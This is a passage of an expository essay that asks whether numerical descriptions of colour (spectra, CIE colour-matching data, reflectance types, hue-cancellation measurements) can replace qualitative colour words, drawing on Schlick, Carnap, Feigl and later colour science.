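# Can a quantitative description replace a qualitative one? Colour experience as the test case

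## What it would mean to replace one description by the other

We can describe the colour of a ripe tomato by how it looks, as red, warm, and closer to orange than to green, or we can describe it with numbers. The skin reflects little of the light at wavelengths below about 580 nanometres and much of the light above 620. The reflected light excites the three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye in certain proportions, which a colour scientist can convert into three coordinates that locate the tomato's colour on a chart. Philosophers of mind ask whether enough of these numbers could serve every purpose that words for the look serve now. They have argued over colour more than over most other experiences, because the look of red is a standard example of something conscious and because the science of colour is old and exact.

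A *qualitative description* describes something by how it looks or feels, with words such as "reddish" or "more like orange than like green". A *quantitative description* uses numbers and mathematical relations, which can describe the firing rate of a cell in the visual cortex or the distance between two colours on a chart as well as the wavelength of a light. A *spectral description* is a quantitative description that gives the power of a light, or the reflectance of a surface, at each wavelength, as a reflectance curve does for the tomato's skin. A *structural description* gives only the relations among items, not what the items are like in themselves. "Orange is more like red than like green" is not yet structural, because a reader who knows colours knows which ones it is about. It becomes structural when letters replace the colour names, as in "A is more like B than like C".

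The way red looks to a person seeing it is the *qualitative character* of the experience, also called a *quale* (plural *qualia*) or, in older writing, a "raw feel". *Physicalism*, as philosophers now use the word, is the view that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by the physical. On this view, all the physical facts about the tomato, the light and the viewer's brain together settle how red the tomato looks to that viewer. A physicalist can still think that nobody could manage without the word "red". Whether physicalism is true is a separate question from whether numbers can replace words, though people who answer one often suppose that they have answered both.

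### One yellow, two concepts

Galileo had taken colour out of physics in the seventeenth century, but the question took its modern form in Moritz Schlick's *General Theory of Knowledge* (1918). Schlick had trained as a physicist under Max Planck and later founded the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists behind logical positivism. In a 1910 paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, he still held that scientific concepts could reduce the whole natural world to quantitative relations but could not deal with pure qualities, which he left to philosophy.

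By 1918 Schlick had given up that division of labour. He now held that there is one reality, a small part of which people can designate in two ways. Crawford illustrates this with yellow in *Schlick, Carnap, and Feigl on the Mind-Body Problem*. What a person sees falls under both the psychological concept "yellow" and the physical concept of a wavelength of 560 to 590 nanometres. The example is a little loose, because the wavelength belongs to the light, while on Schlick's account the seen yellow is part of the viewer's brain. Schlick's claim is that both concepts designate the same thing, but only the quantitative one gives knowledge of it.

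The reason is that Schlick thought knowing a thing meant recognising it as something. One recognises a shape in the distance as an animal, then as a dog, then as one's own dog Fritz. Similarly, light was recognised as a wave, and later as an electromagnetic wave. Knowledge therefore needs two terms, the thing and what one recognises it as. Merely seeing yellow involves only one, so Schlick called it acquaintance (*Kennen*) rather than knowledge proper (*Erkennen*). Lewis, in *Schlick's Critique of Positivism*, quotes him as saying that sensation gives "no knowledge whatsoever of things". By the two-term test, though, the judgement "this is yellow" ought to count as knowledge, since it puts what one sees in a class with lemons and egg yolks. Schlick did allow that people know things in this way in everyday life, but he thought the remembered images they rely on were too blurred for science.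 For science he wanted concepts that get their meaning wholly from their relations to one another, as "point" and "between" do in the axioms of geometry.

Such concepts still have to connect with the world, and Schlick connected them through what he called coincidences. When I touch a sore spot on my leg, I see my fingertip meet the skin and feel it at the same moment, so sight and touch locate the contact at the same point. Other people in the room agree on that point too. Measuring means counting such meetings, for instance when a spectral line falls on a mark on a scale. Colours as seen are not suited to this method, because people do not check a shade against touch or against one another in the same way. A note in Schlick's chapter *Quantitative and Qualitative Knowledge* adds that measuring something differs from merely correlating numbers with it by some artificial rule. This caution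 applies to every attempt to put numbers on experience, so numbering forty paint chips from 1 to 40 does not count as measuring them.

Schlick expected his readers to find this account of knowledge unsatisfying. At the start of the chapter *What Knowledge Is Not*, he had them ask, "Is knowledge nothing more than a mere designating?" He answered that philosophers such as Henri Bergson, who wanted a more intimate grasp of things, had confused knowing a thing with experiencing it.

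Schlick returned to colour in 1935. In *On the Relation Between Psychological and Physical Concepts*, he argued that because a physicist always measures the same frequency for pure light of one particular red, the frequency is enough to designate the colour, and does so more exactly than a word like "Bordeaux-red". He then raised the objection that someone whose eyes are tired, or who has just looked at another colour, or who has taken santonin (an old worm medicine that tints the vision), sees a different colour in the same light. He replied that in each case something physical has also changed in the person's nervous system, so the measurements should include it. If physiologists cannot yet measure that change, what the person does and says can be used instead. Once the numbers cover both the light and the perceiver, he argued, every difference in colour quality goes with a difference in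 the numbers.

Schlick insisted that the correspondence between frequency and colour is a fact of experience which might have been otherwise. He described a world in which the yellow line in the spectrum of sodium keeps its place on the scale but looks yellow, then red, then green, by no rule that anyone can find. In that world colour words would have only a private use. But even a complete correspondence helps only a person who knows both the frequencies and how the colours look. Schlick wrote that if he knows the frequency, he knows what colour he will see. He can know this because he has seen colours before and knows which frequencies went with them. The correspondence does not settle whether someone who had only the numbers could work out how a colour looks.

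### Carnap's translations

By 1935 Schlick was writing under the influence of Rudolf Carnap, who had joined the Circle in the 1920s and had recast the relation between two concepts as a relation between sentences. Both used "physicalism" for a thesis about language, that every statement of science, including psychology, can be translated into the language of physics.

In *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932, reprinted in *Logical Positivism*), Carnap tried the thesis out on two sentences, "the wooden support is firm" and "A is excited". To call the support firm is to say that it has a physical structure that keeps it from visibly bending under a light load. No physicist supposes that firmness is something beyond this structure. Likewise, to call A excited is to say that A's body, especially the nervous system, has a structure that makes A breathe fast and answer questions vehemently. On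 the same pattern, "A sees red" would mean that A's body is in whatever state makes A stop at the traffic light, pick the ripe tomatoes and answer "red".

Critics objected that physiologists knew far too little to name the structure. Carnap replied that speakers can refer to a structure by its effects, as they do when they call wood firm. Critics also objected that A has a feeling in addition to the bodily state. Carnap answered that a sentence has no more content than someone can test. Nobody can test whether another person has this additional feeling, so he concluded that talk of it is meaningless.

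For decades philosophers took this to be the claim that words for experiences mean the same as words for behaviour, which Crawford argues is a misreading. Carnap distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two sentences are *L-equivalent* if each can be derived from the other by logic alone, and *P-equivalent* if the derivation also uses laws of nature. For psychology he required only P-equivalence. The law linking the two sentences "need not be analytic", that is, true by virtue of meaning. Crawford's case is strong for Carnap's writings of 1934 and 1935, which state the distinction explicitly. It fits the 1932 argument less well, because dismissing the surplus as meaningless, as Carnap does there, is a claim about what words mean.

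Suppose neuroscientists establish that a person sees yellow when, and only when, the brain is in state N. "A sees yellow" and "A's brain is in state N" are then P-equivalent, and a scientist may infer either from the other. But the law that permits this inference contains the qualitative word "yellow", which the scientists needed to find the law and still need to state it. Carnap's translation lets people exchange one sentence for the other, but it does not show that they could have done without the qualitative one from the start.

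Carnap soon required even less than this. From 1936 he replaced full definitions with *reduction sentences*, which tie a word to something observable only under certain test conditions. One for "sees red" might be "If someone shows A a light and asks A its colour, then A sees red if and only if A answers 'red'." If nobody asks, the rule doesn't determine whether A sees red. Because such a rule covers only some cases, it doesn't allow scientists to eliminate the word from the language.

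### Feigl and the blind scientist

Herbert Feigl, a student of Schlick's who left Vienna for the United States in 1930, for a time claimed more than Carnap did. In 1934 he wrote of a "logical" translation between the mental and the physical language. By 1950 he had withdrawn the claim, for a persuasive reason. Nobody can find out which cells are firing by reflecting on the word "yellow". If "seeing yellow" and "being in state N" meant the same, researchers could complete the science of brain and experience that way, without experiments.

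Feigl's long essay *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958, reissued as a book in 1967) restated Schlick's earlier picture using a distinction from Bertrand Russell. We have *knowledge by acquaintance* of what we meet directly in experience, and *knowledge by description* of what we can only specify. Anthony Eden had met Queen Elizabeth II and Feigl had only read about her, but they knew of the same queen. Feigl held that, in the same way, a person who sees yellow is acquainted with the same event that a brain scientist describes. "I happen to know (by acquaintance) what the neurophysiologist refers to," he wrote.

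Feigl's example of a person who lacks acquaintance with colour is a scientist deaf and blind from birth, with supreme intelligence and instruments that can be read by touch. This scientist could in principle build the whole of natural science, including astronomy and the psychology of vision, and could predict what sighted people will say about tomatoes. But the scientist would not have the experiences, and so could not name one correctly if it occurred. On Feigl's account, merely having an experience is not knowledge, because it involves no claim that could be true or false, whereas knowledge by acquaintance involves claims such as "this is red". Frank Jackson later based the knowledge argument against physicalism on a similar case, a scientist who has never seen red, but he thought that she lacked much more than the ability to apply a label.

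Schlick had assigned the form of the world to physics and its content to experience. Feigl objected that what people say about how colours look is relational too. His examples were "Orange is more similar to red than it is to green" and the ordering of colours by hue, brightness and saturation. If he was right, a good part of what a qualitative description conveys is already structure, so numbers could plausibly replace it. If any part can't be replaced, it is the part that isn't relational.

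Feigl also acknowledged that evidence alone could not establish his view. He imagined an "autocerebroscope", a screen on which a person watches the currents in his own brain while he listens to a tune. A crescendo in the tune matches a crescendo on the screen. No better evidence is conceivable, but Feigl conceded that it would fit equally well with two parallel series of events, one mental and one physical. He preferred a single series because he saw no good reason to posit a second. Carnap, replying in 1963, denied that the disagreement was about a fact. He considered it "a question concerning the choice of language", and he was content to choose the language with one series.

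### Four standards of replacement

The three philosophers agreed that "yellow" is related to some set of quantities but disagreed about how. Their differences yield four standards that a quantitative description might have to meet to count as replacing a qualitative one.

1. Both descriptions pick out the same thing. Schlick claimed this in 1918 and Feigl in 1958.
2. Both descriptions mean the same, so that anyone who understands them can tell by reflection alone that they agree. Feigl claimed this in 1934 and took it back.
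3. The qualitative fact is *deducible in principle* from the quantitative ones: a reasoner with unlimited intelligence could derive it from a complete physical description by reasoning alone, without the help of a law that already mentions the quality.
4. The quantitative facts explain the qualitative one. They make it intelligible why the tomato looks like this and not some other way.

Heat shows that two descriptions can pick out the same property without meaning the same thing. The temperature of a gas and the average energy of its moving molecules are one property. For an ideal gas the relation is a simple proportion, E = (3/2)kT, where E is the average energy with which a molecule moves through space, T the absolute temperature and k a constant of nature. Yet people could tell hot ovens from cold ones thousands of years before anyone measured a molecule, and physicists had to discover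 the connection. A definition can hide such a discovery. Feigl, following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, pointed out that the identity of gas pressure with the push of the molecules on the walls looks like a matter of words if a textbook defines pressure that way, but was a discovery if "pressure" stands for whatever a pressure gauge measures.

A physicist can, however, use the assumption that the molecules speed up, together with a description of the instrument, to deduce that the gas in a gas thermometer will expand. The physicist can also derive heat conduction and diffusion from the molecular theory. So two descriptions can differ in meaning even though one fact follows from the other. They can also refer to the same thing when neither implies or explains the other. Feigl's example is Washington, which is both the seat of the United States government and the city where the temperature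 was 43 degrees Fahrenheit at eleven o'clock on a certain January morning in 1956.

Deducing a fact is also different from explaining it. A cook can work out how hot an oven is from the height of the mercury in a thermometer, but the mercury does not make the oven hot. Conversely, some derivations in the physics of heat reach their conclusions only with very high probability, as Feigl noted. A physicist who shows that a cup of coffee will almost certainly cool has explained the cooling without strictly deducing it.

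Still, heat is an imperfect guide to colour. Physicists derive the behaviour of gases and thermometers from the motion of molecules. They don't derive the warmth that a hand feels, which occurs in the person. With colour, the look is what needs explaining, and locating it in the viewer instead of the tomato doesn't explain it. Feigl saw the difference. Magnets and crystals give scientists several kinds of evidence for one hidden structure, whereas a person who sees yellow needs no evidence for the experience: "it is not evidenced, it is evident!" He thought this was compatible with the experience being identical to a physical event, and it may be. But even if two descriptions are of one event, someone who has only the physical description may be unable to say why the event should look yellow. Joseph Levine later called this difficulty the explanatory gap.

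## Two lights with different spectra and the same look

The simplest quantitative replacement for a colour word is a wavelength, about 650 nanometres for "red" and about 580 for "yellow". Schlick's example of pure light seems to support this proposal, but it fails for other lights. The light from a tomato covers the whole long-wavelength end of the spectrum, so no single wavelength describes it. A suitable mixture of red and green light can also look yellow with nothing in it near 580 nanometres, because the eye passes on little of the information in a spectrum.

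### Three numbers from a whole spectrum

Colour vision in daylight depends on three kinds of cell in the retina, the *cones*. L cones are most sensitive to long wavelengths, M cones to middle wavelengths and S cones to short wavelengths. Robertson (1992) points out in *Color Perception* that the popular names "red, green and blue cones" are misleading. The L cones respond most strongly to light of about 570 nanometres, which usually looks yellow. Between 540 and 570 nanometres both the L and the M cones respond, in a ratio that changes with the wavelength. If only one kind responded there, a viewer could not tell a change of wavelength from a change of intensity.

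The wavelength of a photon affects only the chance that a cone will absorb it. Once absorbed, every photon has the same effect, a principle that Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, call univariance. Suppose an M cone is half as likely to absorb a photon at one wavelength as at another. Light at the first wavelength then produces the same response as light at the second if it has twice as many photons. A single kind of cone is therefore colour-blind, and people see colours only because the visual system compares the responses of the three kinds.

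Each kind of cone turns a whole spectrum into one number. If *s* is the power of the light at a wavelength and *l* the sensitivity of the L cones there, the L response is a sum of products:

L = l₄₀₀s₄₀₀ + l₄₁₀s₄₁₀ + … + l₇₀₀s₇₀₀

The M and S responses are sums of the same form, each with its own sensitivities. A spectrum sampled every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 consists of 31 numbers, which the cones reduce to three. Any change to the 31 numbers that leaves the three sums unchanged is invisible, and such changes have 31 − 3 = 28 independent directions. Sampling every 5 nanometres gives 61 numbers and 58 invisible directions. Some lights cannot change in all of these directions, because power cannot fall below zero at any wavelength. Pure light of 500 nanometres has no exact match, because every mixture that comes close to it looks paler.

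Two lights that differ only in these invisible ways are *metamers*: they have different spectra but look the same to an observer under the same conditions. Robertson's example is a pure yellow. About 6 watts of green light at 540 nanometres and 25 watts of red light at 650 have the same effect on the cones as about 10 watts at 580. Anyone can check this against the standard table of 1931, which Munsell Colour Science for Painters reprints. For each wavelength the table gives three weights. They are not cone sensitivities, but to a good approximation they are fixed combinations of them, so two lights with the same three totals (X, Y and Z) also produce the same three cone responses. One watt at 540 nanometres contributes 0.2904, 0.9540 and 0.0203 to the totals. One watt at 650 contributes 0.2835, 0.1070 and 0.0000, and one watt at 580 contributes 0.9163, 0.8700 and 0.0017. Slightly adjusting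 Robertson's round figures gives this result:

| Light | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 watts at 540 nm (green) | 1.80 | 5.91 | 0.13 |
| 26 watts at 650 nm (red) | 7.37 | 2.78 | 0.00 |
| Both together | 9.17 | 8.70 | 0.13 |
| 10 watts at 580 nm (yellow) | 9.16 | 8.70 | 0.02 |

The small difference in Z means the mixture is slightly paler than the pure yellow. Adding about 0.06 watts of blue light at 450 nanometres to the yellow removes the difference. The two lights now match, although they have no wavelength in common and one has more than three times the power of the other.

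### The matches behind the table

The table is based on experiments that W. D. Wright at Imperial College and J. Guild at the National Physical Laboratory carried out independently in the late 1920s. Broadbent retraces the steps from their readings to the published figures in *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*. Wright's ten observers looked at a square about two degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Light of a single wavelength filled one half, and a mixture of three *primaries* (red light at 650 nanometres, green at 530 and blue at 460) filled the other. The observer adjusted the amounts of the primaries until the two halves looked the same. Guild's seven observers did much the same with primaries he made by putting coloured filters in front of white lamps.

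For most wavelengths, no mixture of the three primaries is vivid enough to match the test light. The observer then has to add one of the primaries to the test light to make it paler, and the experimenter records that amount as a negative number. Wright had to add a little blue to a yellow of 582 nanometres before red and green could match it, and he set his units so that the matching amounts of red and green were equal.

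The two sets of results were almost identical once Guild converted them to the same primaries. The observers differed, however, in how much of each primary they needed to match a standard white. The share of red ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 in Wright's group, because people have different amounts of yellow pigment in front of the central retina. Guild averaged and smoothed the two sets, and in 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French name) adopted the result, an average of seventeen people, as its *standard observer*. Broadbent could reproduce the official figures closely but not exactly, because nobody published the smoothed averages.

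Wright and Guild tested one wavelength at a time, whereas the table is supposed to work for any light. What makes this possible is a set of regularities named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Hermann Grassmann:

1. If light A matches light B, then B matches A.
2. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.
3. If A matches B, they still match when both become twice as strong, or stronger or weaker by any other factor.
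4. If A matches B and C matches D, then A and C together match B and D together.

The third and fourth laws allow a scientist to treat the light from a tomato as a sum of single-wavelength lights, look up the match for each and add the matches together. The laws are findings about observers, and Robertson notes that they break down in some extreme conditions. Where they hold, adding the numbers corresponds to adding the lights. The CIE's figures therefore have a stronger claim to be measurements than the numbers on a row of paint chips, which Schlick would have refused to call measurements.

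The observers, though, were judging how things looked. They didn't have to name a colour, only to decide when the two halves of the square looked the same. Brainard and Stockman's notation reflects this. They write "=" for two lights that are physically identical and "~" for two that look alike, and the basic equation of colour measurement uses "~". Berthier, Prencipe and Provenzi (2025), in *A quantum information-based refoundation of color perception concepts*, similarly distinguish between registering a colour qualitatively, as "an incommunicable sensation in the observer's mind", and quantitatively, by setting a match that someone else can write down. They add that repeated settings scatter around a most probable value, so even the match is an average. A reader who had never seen colours could learn from Wright's and Guild's complete records which lights look alike, but not how any of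 them looks.

Physiological measurements might make even the judgement of sameness unnecessary. Researchers can measure how cones from a dissected retina absorb light, and a physicist could use such measurements to calculate which lights produce equal responses. Since the rest of the visual system receives only those responses, the physicist could predict that the yellow light and the mixture will look the same without asking anyone. The only further assumption is that the same events in the brain go with the same look. The calculation therefore explains a qualitative fact, which was the most demanding of the four standards of replacement. But it explains only that the two lights look alike, and it would explain this equally well if both looked blue. In practice, such calculations still depend on people's judgements, because the cone sensitivities that the CIE has proposed as a standard are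 based mainly on experiments in which people judge lights.

### One light with several looks

The standard observer is defined for a small patch of light seen on its own. Robertson describes a light that looks yellowish orange when seen alone and brown when a much brighter white surrounds it. The patch sends the same spectrum to the eye in both cases. Brown, grey and olive appear only when the light seems to come from the surface of an object, so no lamp in a dark room looks brown. A dark grey sheet of paper in daylight sends far more light to the eye than a white sheet in a windowless office, yet the grey sheet still looks grey and the white sheet white.

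Stronger effects are possible in the laboratory. The psychologist Dejan Todorović collected several in a commentary printed with Byrne and Hilbert's *Color realism and color science* (2003). In one, patches that looked only blue to violet on one background showed all the main colours of the hue circle on another. In a second, an experimenter made a grey patch look anything from pitch black to white, and even luminous, by changing only the light around it.

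In these cases a fuller measurement could include the surround, but that would not explain why people disagreed about a photograph of a striped dress that spread over the internet in February 2015. Some saw the dress as blue and black and others as white and gold, often while looking at the same screen together. The dress itself was blue and black. The usual explanation is that the photograph gives few clues to the lighting, so viewers unconsciously make different assumptions about it. Someone who assumes the dress is in bluish shadow discounts the blue and sees white cloth. Schlick had already replied to cases like this that the measurements must cover the perceiver too. If the usual explanation is right, they would have to include each viewer's unconscious assumptions about the lighting.

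Colour scientists have formulas that calculate how things look from physical measurements. One gives the lightness of a surface on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white) as 116 times the cube root of Y/Yₙ, minus 16, where Y is the total from the 1931 table and Yₙ the total for a white reference. A grey that reflects a fifth of the light has a lightness of roughly 52, about halfway up the scale. Berthier and colleagues complain that such formulas are curve-fitting with no theory behind them. The curve-fitting also matters for the question of replacement, because researchers fit the curves to people's judgements of how light or colourful things look and could not have found the cube root without them.

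### Colour as a way of reflecting light

The numbers so far have described light, which changes from moment to moment. A tomato carried from a sunny garden into a kitchen with a yellowish bulb sends a very different spectrum to the eye, but it still looks red. The philosophers Byrne and Hilbert conclude that its colour must be something the tomato keeps in both places. They propose its reflectance, the proportion of light that the surface reflects at each wavelength. They later conceded that the way things look is less stable than they had suggested, but their argument requires only approximate stability.

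Metamers are an immediate difficulty, since they are surfaces that look exactly alike despite having very different reflectances. Byrne and Hilbert answer that a colour is a *type* of reflectance, a set with many members. They needed such sets anyway, because two purple objects rarely have the same reflectance curve. Purple is a large set, an exact shade of purple is a smaller one, and metamers belong to the same small set. To cover coloured glass and lamps such as traffic lights, they widen the definition to the ratio of all the light leaving a surface to the light falling on it. A lamp that reflects a tenth of the incident light and emits 5 units of its own has a ratio of 0.6 when 10 units fall on it and 0.15 when 100 units do. The ratio therefore depends on the illumination chosen for the calculation, but for each choice even a lamp in total darkness has a definite ratio.

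They deal with brown by separating a colour from the conditions for seeing it. A thermostat detects that a room is below 65 degrees Fahrenheit only if someone has set its dial correctly, but nobody infers that the temperature depends on the dial. Likewise, people can see that a chip is brown only when something lighter is in view, but the chip is brown regardless. An isolated patch gives the visual system too little information to work out a reflectance, so the colours people see in such patches will often be illusions. On this view, the people who saw a white and gold dress were wrong about the dress.

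Todorović asked which background shows the true shade of a surface that reflects 20 per cent of the light. Other commentators pointed out that two paints may match in daylight but differ under a lamp, and asked which lighting defines the types of reflectance. Byrne and Hilbert replied that they owed no independent test of which appearance is correct, and that some facts about exact shades may be unknowable. When asked precisely which type of reflectance goes with which colour experience, they wrote, "We admit we cannot do that". This may not be an objection to their claim about what colours are, but it means that their theory, as it stands, cannot supply the numbers to replace a word for an exact shade.

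Similarity is a harder test. Purple looks more like blue than like green, and orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while some yellows don't look mixed at all. Typical reflectance curves for purple, blue and green objects show no such pattern. Byrne and Hilbert attribute the pattern to how vision represents reflectances. They propose that a person sees an object as having certain proportions of four magnitudes, R, Y, G and B, much as one might describe a rectangle's height as 25 per cent of its height and width together. An orange object might look 60 per cent R and 40 per cent Y, while a pure yellow one looks 100 per cent Y. A purple object might look 55 per cent R and 45 per cent B, and it resembles blue because both have a large proportion of B.

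The theory works only if these magnitudes are physical, so Byrne and Hilbert sketch a way to derive them from how strongly the object would stimulate the three kinds of cone, L, M and S, under light of equal energy at every wavelength. The object has some R if the L response is greater than the M response, and some G if M is greater than L. It has some Y if L and M together exceed S, and some B if S exceeds their sum. If L is 60, M is 40 and S is 95, and the differences themselves serve as the values, then R is 60 − 40 = 20 and Y is 100 − 95 = 5. The object is therefore 80 per cent R and 20 per cent Y, the proportions that Byrne and Hilbert suggest for a tomato.

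A real tomato would not give these numbers. Under the recipe, a white surface has no hue only if its S equals the sum of its L and M. A tomato reflects so little short-wavelength light that its S would be far below that sum, and it would come out more yellow than red. Several commentators objected that the relation between cone responses and pure hues is not this simple. Byrne and Hilbert agreed, and said they had meant only to show that nothing prevents such magnitudes from being physical. That is a fair defence of the possibility, but correcting the recipe would require adjusting it until its results agreed with what people report about red and yellow.

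### Who chooses the groups

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick raised the same worry about the reflectance types themselves. He imagined a man called Adam who lists four properties: being made of sulphur, being made of iron, being made of table salt and being spherical. Anything with at least one of them is "of Adam's type". A magnet would be of this type even if Adam had never lived, but it has nothing interesting in common with a grain of salt except a place on his list. Van Gulick argued that the reflectances of red things, though perhaps less of a jumble, similarly count as one type only because human vision treats them alike. Shapes, by contrast, figure in many regularities that don't depend on anyone seeing them. He concluded that being red may be more like being beautiful than like being square.

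Byrne and Hilbert had already granted much of this. They wrote that a physicist with no interest in human perceivers would find the types a "motley jumble", but that the types are real, and that rubies would have had their distinctive reflectance even if humans had never evolved. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that colours exist only in the mind, but Van Gulick had accepted that rubies would keep their reflectance. His point was about why these reflectances, among the countless possible sets, belong together, and the explanation involves perceivers.

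A quantitative description of colour can include perceivers without relying on their reports. The sensitivities of the cones are physical facts, and they are enough to determine which surfaces match under a given light, but not where red ends and orange begins, or which reflectances look red without a trace of yellow. Facts about the brain beyond the cones might determine that as well, but the reflectances alone do not.

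Byrne and Hilbert hold that redness is identical with a type of reflectance, and they reject the rival view that it is a further, non-physical quality of the tomato's skin. But they deny that one could derive this identity from the physical facts about tomatoes and a detailed account of how colours appear. They think one would also need a theory of what makes a brain state represent one property rather than another, and they find none of the existing theories convincing. Like Schlick in 1918, they claim only that the two descriptions pick out the same thing, though they place the colour on the tomato rather than in the viewer's brain.

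## Measuring redness by cancelling it with green

The observers behind the 1931 colour-matching table only had to decide when two lights looked the same. In the 1950s Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson, psychologists at Eastman Kodak, asked instead whether a single light still looked reddish. They wanted to quantify a theory that the German physiologist Ewald Hering had built in the 1870s from descriptions of how colours look.

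### Hering's four hues

Orange looks mixed, but one particular yellow does not. Hering found that one red, one green and one blue also look unmixed. These four are the *unique hues*, which the CIE's vocabulary defines as hues that cannot be described further using any hue name other than their own. Berthier and colleagues call such definitions naive, and this one does rely on the reader already knowing the hues.

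Hering also noticed that a colour can be reddish blue or greenish blue but never reddish green or yellowish blue. Anyone with two coloured lamps can test this, so it isn't just a rule about words, like the rule that no bachelor is married. If someone slowly adds green light to a reddish light, the redness fades, disappears and "gives way to greenness", as David Krantz put it in a passage that *Geometry of color perception. Part 2* quotes. In between, the light looks yellowish, bluish or white. There may be exceptions. *Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* limits the rule to normal viewing, and some people have reported seeing red and green in the same place when an apparatus held the image still on the retina.

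Hering explained the rule with what is now called *opponent-process theory*. He proposed that the visual system has three pairs of opposed processes, one for red and green, one for yellow and blue, and one for white and black. Each pair can move away from its resting state in either direction but not in both at once, so no light can look both red and green. Hering inferred this opposition in the nervous system from how colours look. *From pictures to reality* points out that physiologists at the time did not yet know that nerve cells could inhibit one another.

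Most researchers preferred a simpler theory, in which each of the three kinds of cone produces its own sensation of red, green or blue, and people see yellow when the red and green sensations are equal. That theory came with numbers from colour-matching experiments, which Hering's lacked. But Hurvich and Jameson (1957), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, listed several facts that it explained poorly. Colour-blind people lose hues in pairs, either red and green or yellow and blue. And when the whole spectrum gets brighter, yellow and blue become more prominent, and red and green less so.

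### Adding green until the red has gone

If red and green exclude each other, an experimenter can measure the redness of a light by the amount of green light needed to remove it. Hurvich and Jameson did this with two observers, H and J, who were presumably themselves. The first step, according to York University's *Hue Cancellation Method*, was to find each observer's unique hues. The two observers' cancelling lights therefore differed slightly. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo, 2023) lists them as 475 (blue), 500 (green), 580 (yellow) and 700 (red) nanometres for H, and 467, 490, 588 and 700 for J.

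The observer then looked at lights of one wavelength at a time. H added green light of 500 nanometres to an orange light until the mixture looked neither reddish nor greenish, which left a yellowish white. A violet light treated in the same way became bluish white. For greenish lights, the observer added red instead. In a second set of trials, the observer cancelled yellow with blue and blue with yellow. The result of each trial was the energy of the added light. The observer had to say only when a light stopped looking red, not how red it was.

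Hurvich and Jameson plotted the results as two curves across the spectrum. One is positive where a light looks reddish and negative where it looks greenish, and the other does the same for yellow and blue. Lights at the short-wavelength end look both reddish and bluish, so they appear violet. As wavelength increases, the red-green curve crosses zero at the observer's unique blue, the yellow-blue curve crosses zero at unique green, and the red-green curve crosses zero again at unique yellow. Beyond that, lights look orange and then red.

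To express the hue at one wavelength as a number, Hurvich and Jameson divided one response by the total of the two. Their example was light of 550 nanometres, which looks yellowish green. They also derived curves for the CIE's standard observer, and a pair of formulas that Deane Judd had proposed in 1951 gives approximate values:

redness = X − Y

yellowness = 0.4 × (Y − Z)

At 550 nanometres the 1931 table has X = 0.433, Y = 0.995 and Z = 0.009. Redness is −0.56, meaning a greenness of 0.56, and yellowness is 0.39. The hue is 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.56), or about 41 per cent yellow and 59 per cent green. To calculate how vivid the light looks, Hurvich and Jameson divided the sum of the two hue responses by that sum plus the white response, which they took to equal brightness (Y). This gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.995), or 49 per cent. The same calculation for a violet light of 440 nanometres gives 98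 per cent, and violet does look much more vivid than the 550-nanometre light.

Hurvich and Jameson also used the numbers to make predictions. They assumed that yellow and blue responses grow by about 20 per cent relative to red and green ones each time a light becomes ten times brighter. An orange that is half red and half yellow should then become 55 per cent yellow (1.2 / 2.2). They calculated how far the wavelength would have to shift to keep the hue constant, and compared the results with shifts that the psychologist D. M. Purdy had measured twenty years earlier.

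### What the amounts measure

Larimer, Krantz and Cicerone (1974), in *Opponent-process additivity—I*, tested whether the cancelling amounts add up as the lights do, which would give them the same claim to be measurements as colour-matching figures. They tested two conditions. A light that looks neither reddish nor greenish should stay that way when it becomes brighter or dimmer, and a mixture of two such lights should also look neither reddish nor greenish. Krantz had proved that redness is a weighted sum of the same three numbers that determine colour matches if and only if both conditions hold. If they do, the choice of green light for cancelling affects only the unit.

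Five observers each practised for ten to twenty hours before the experiment. They saw a light for one second, called it "reddish" or "greenish", and waited in the dark for twenty seconds before the next. The experimenters changed the wavelength in small steps until the answer changed. For three observers, the wavelengths of pure yellow and pure blue stayed the same as the brightness varied by a factor of between 10 and 100. Pure yellow shifted for one of the other two observers and pure blue for the other, both by less than 5 nanometres. Mixtures of a pure yellow and a pure blue also looked neither reddish nor greenish, whatever the proportions. Additivity held less well for yellowness and blueness in a companion study, where every observer departed from it slightly in the same direction.

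At least for red and green, the amounts needed for cancellation behave like measurements of how much redness or greenness there is to remove. How red a light looks also depends on how much white is mixed with it. Larimer and colleagues point out that adding a suitable white to a red light makes it look less red, but cancelling the redness still takes the same amount of green.

In *hue scaling*, people describe the appearance of a colour directly. Abramov, Gordon and colleagues (2012), in *Sex and vision II*, showed 105 people half-second flashes of light in 10-nanometre steps across the spectrum. After each flash, the participants rated the hue as percentages of red, yellow, green and blue that added up to 100, and then said what percentage of the whole sensation was coloured. Nobody used red and green together, although the rules allowed it, which supports Hering's rule. The study is weaker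 evidence that there are exactly four basic hues, because the experimenters offered no other names.

### Whose green?

People agree much less about which light is a pure green than about which lights match. Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, reproduces figures for 50 people with normal colour vision, originally from a study by Hurvich and others:

| Wavelength of unique green (nm) | 490 | 500 | 503 | 507 | 513 | 517 |
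|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 5 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Each of these lights would show a trace of blue or yellow to at least 35 of the 50. Other experiments have found a wider spread, from 490 to 555 nanometres. This range overlaps with the lights that some people call pure blue (458 to 495) at one end and those that some call pure yellow (544 to 594) at the other.

Differences in the cones do not seem to account for this. Most of the people in one of Abramov and colleagues' two groups also mixed red and green light to match a yellow light. The result of this test depends directly on the sensitivities of the L and M cones, but people's matches did not correlate with the wavelengths of their unique hues. Apparently, we would still have to ask a person which yellow looked pure even if we knew all their colour matches.

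Hansen points out a further difference between greenness and temperature. Two people may disagree about whether a bath at 35 degrees is hot, but if they disagree about whether 40 degrees is hotter than 35, one of them is wrong. Suppose that one person's pure green is at 500 nanometres and another's is at 510. The first will find a 500-nanometre light greener than a 510-nanometre light, and the second will find the reverse. It is hard to say that either is mistaken, so a scale of greenness has to be specific to one person.

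### Cells that compare the wrong colours

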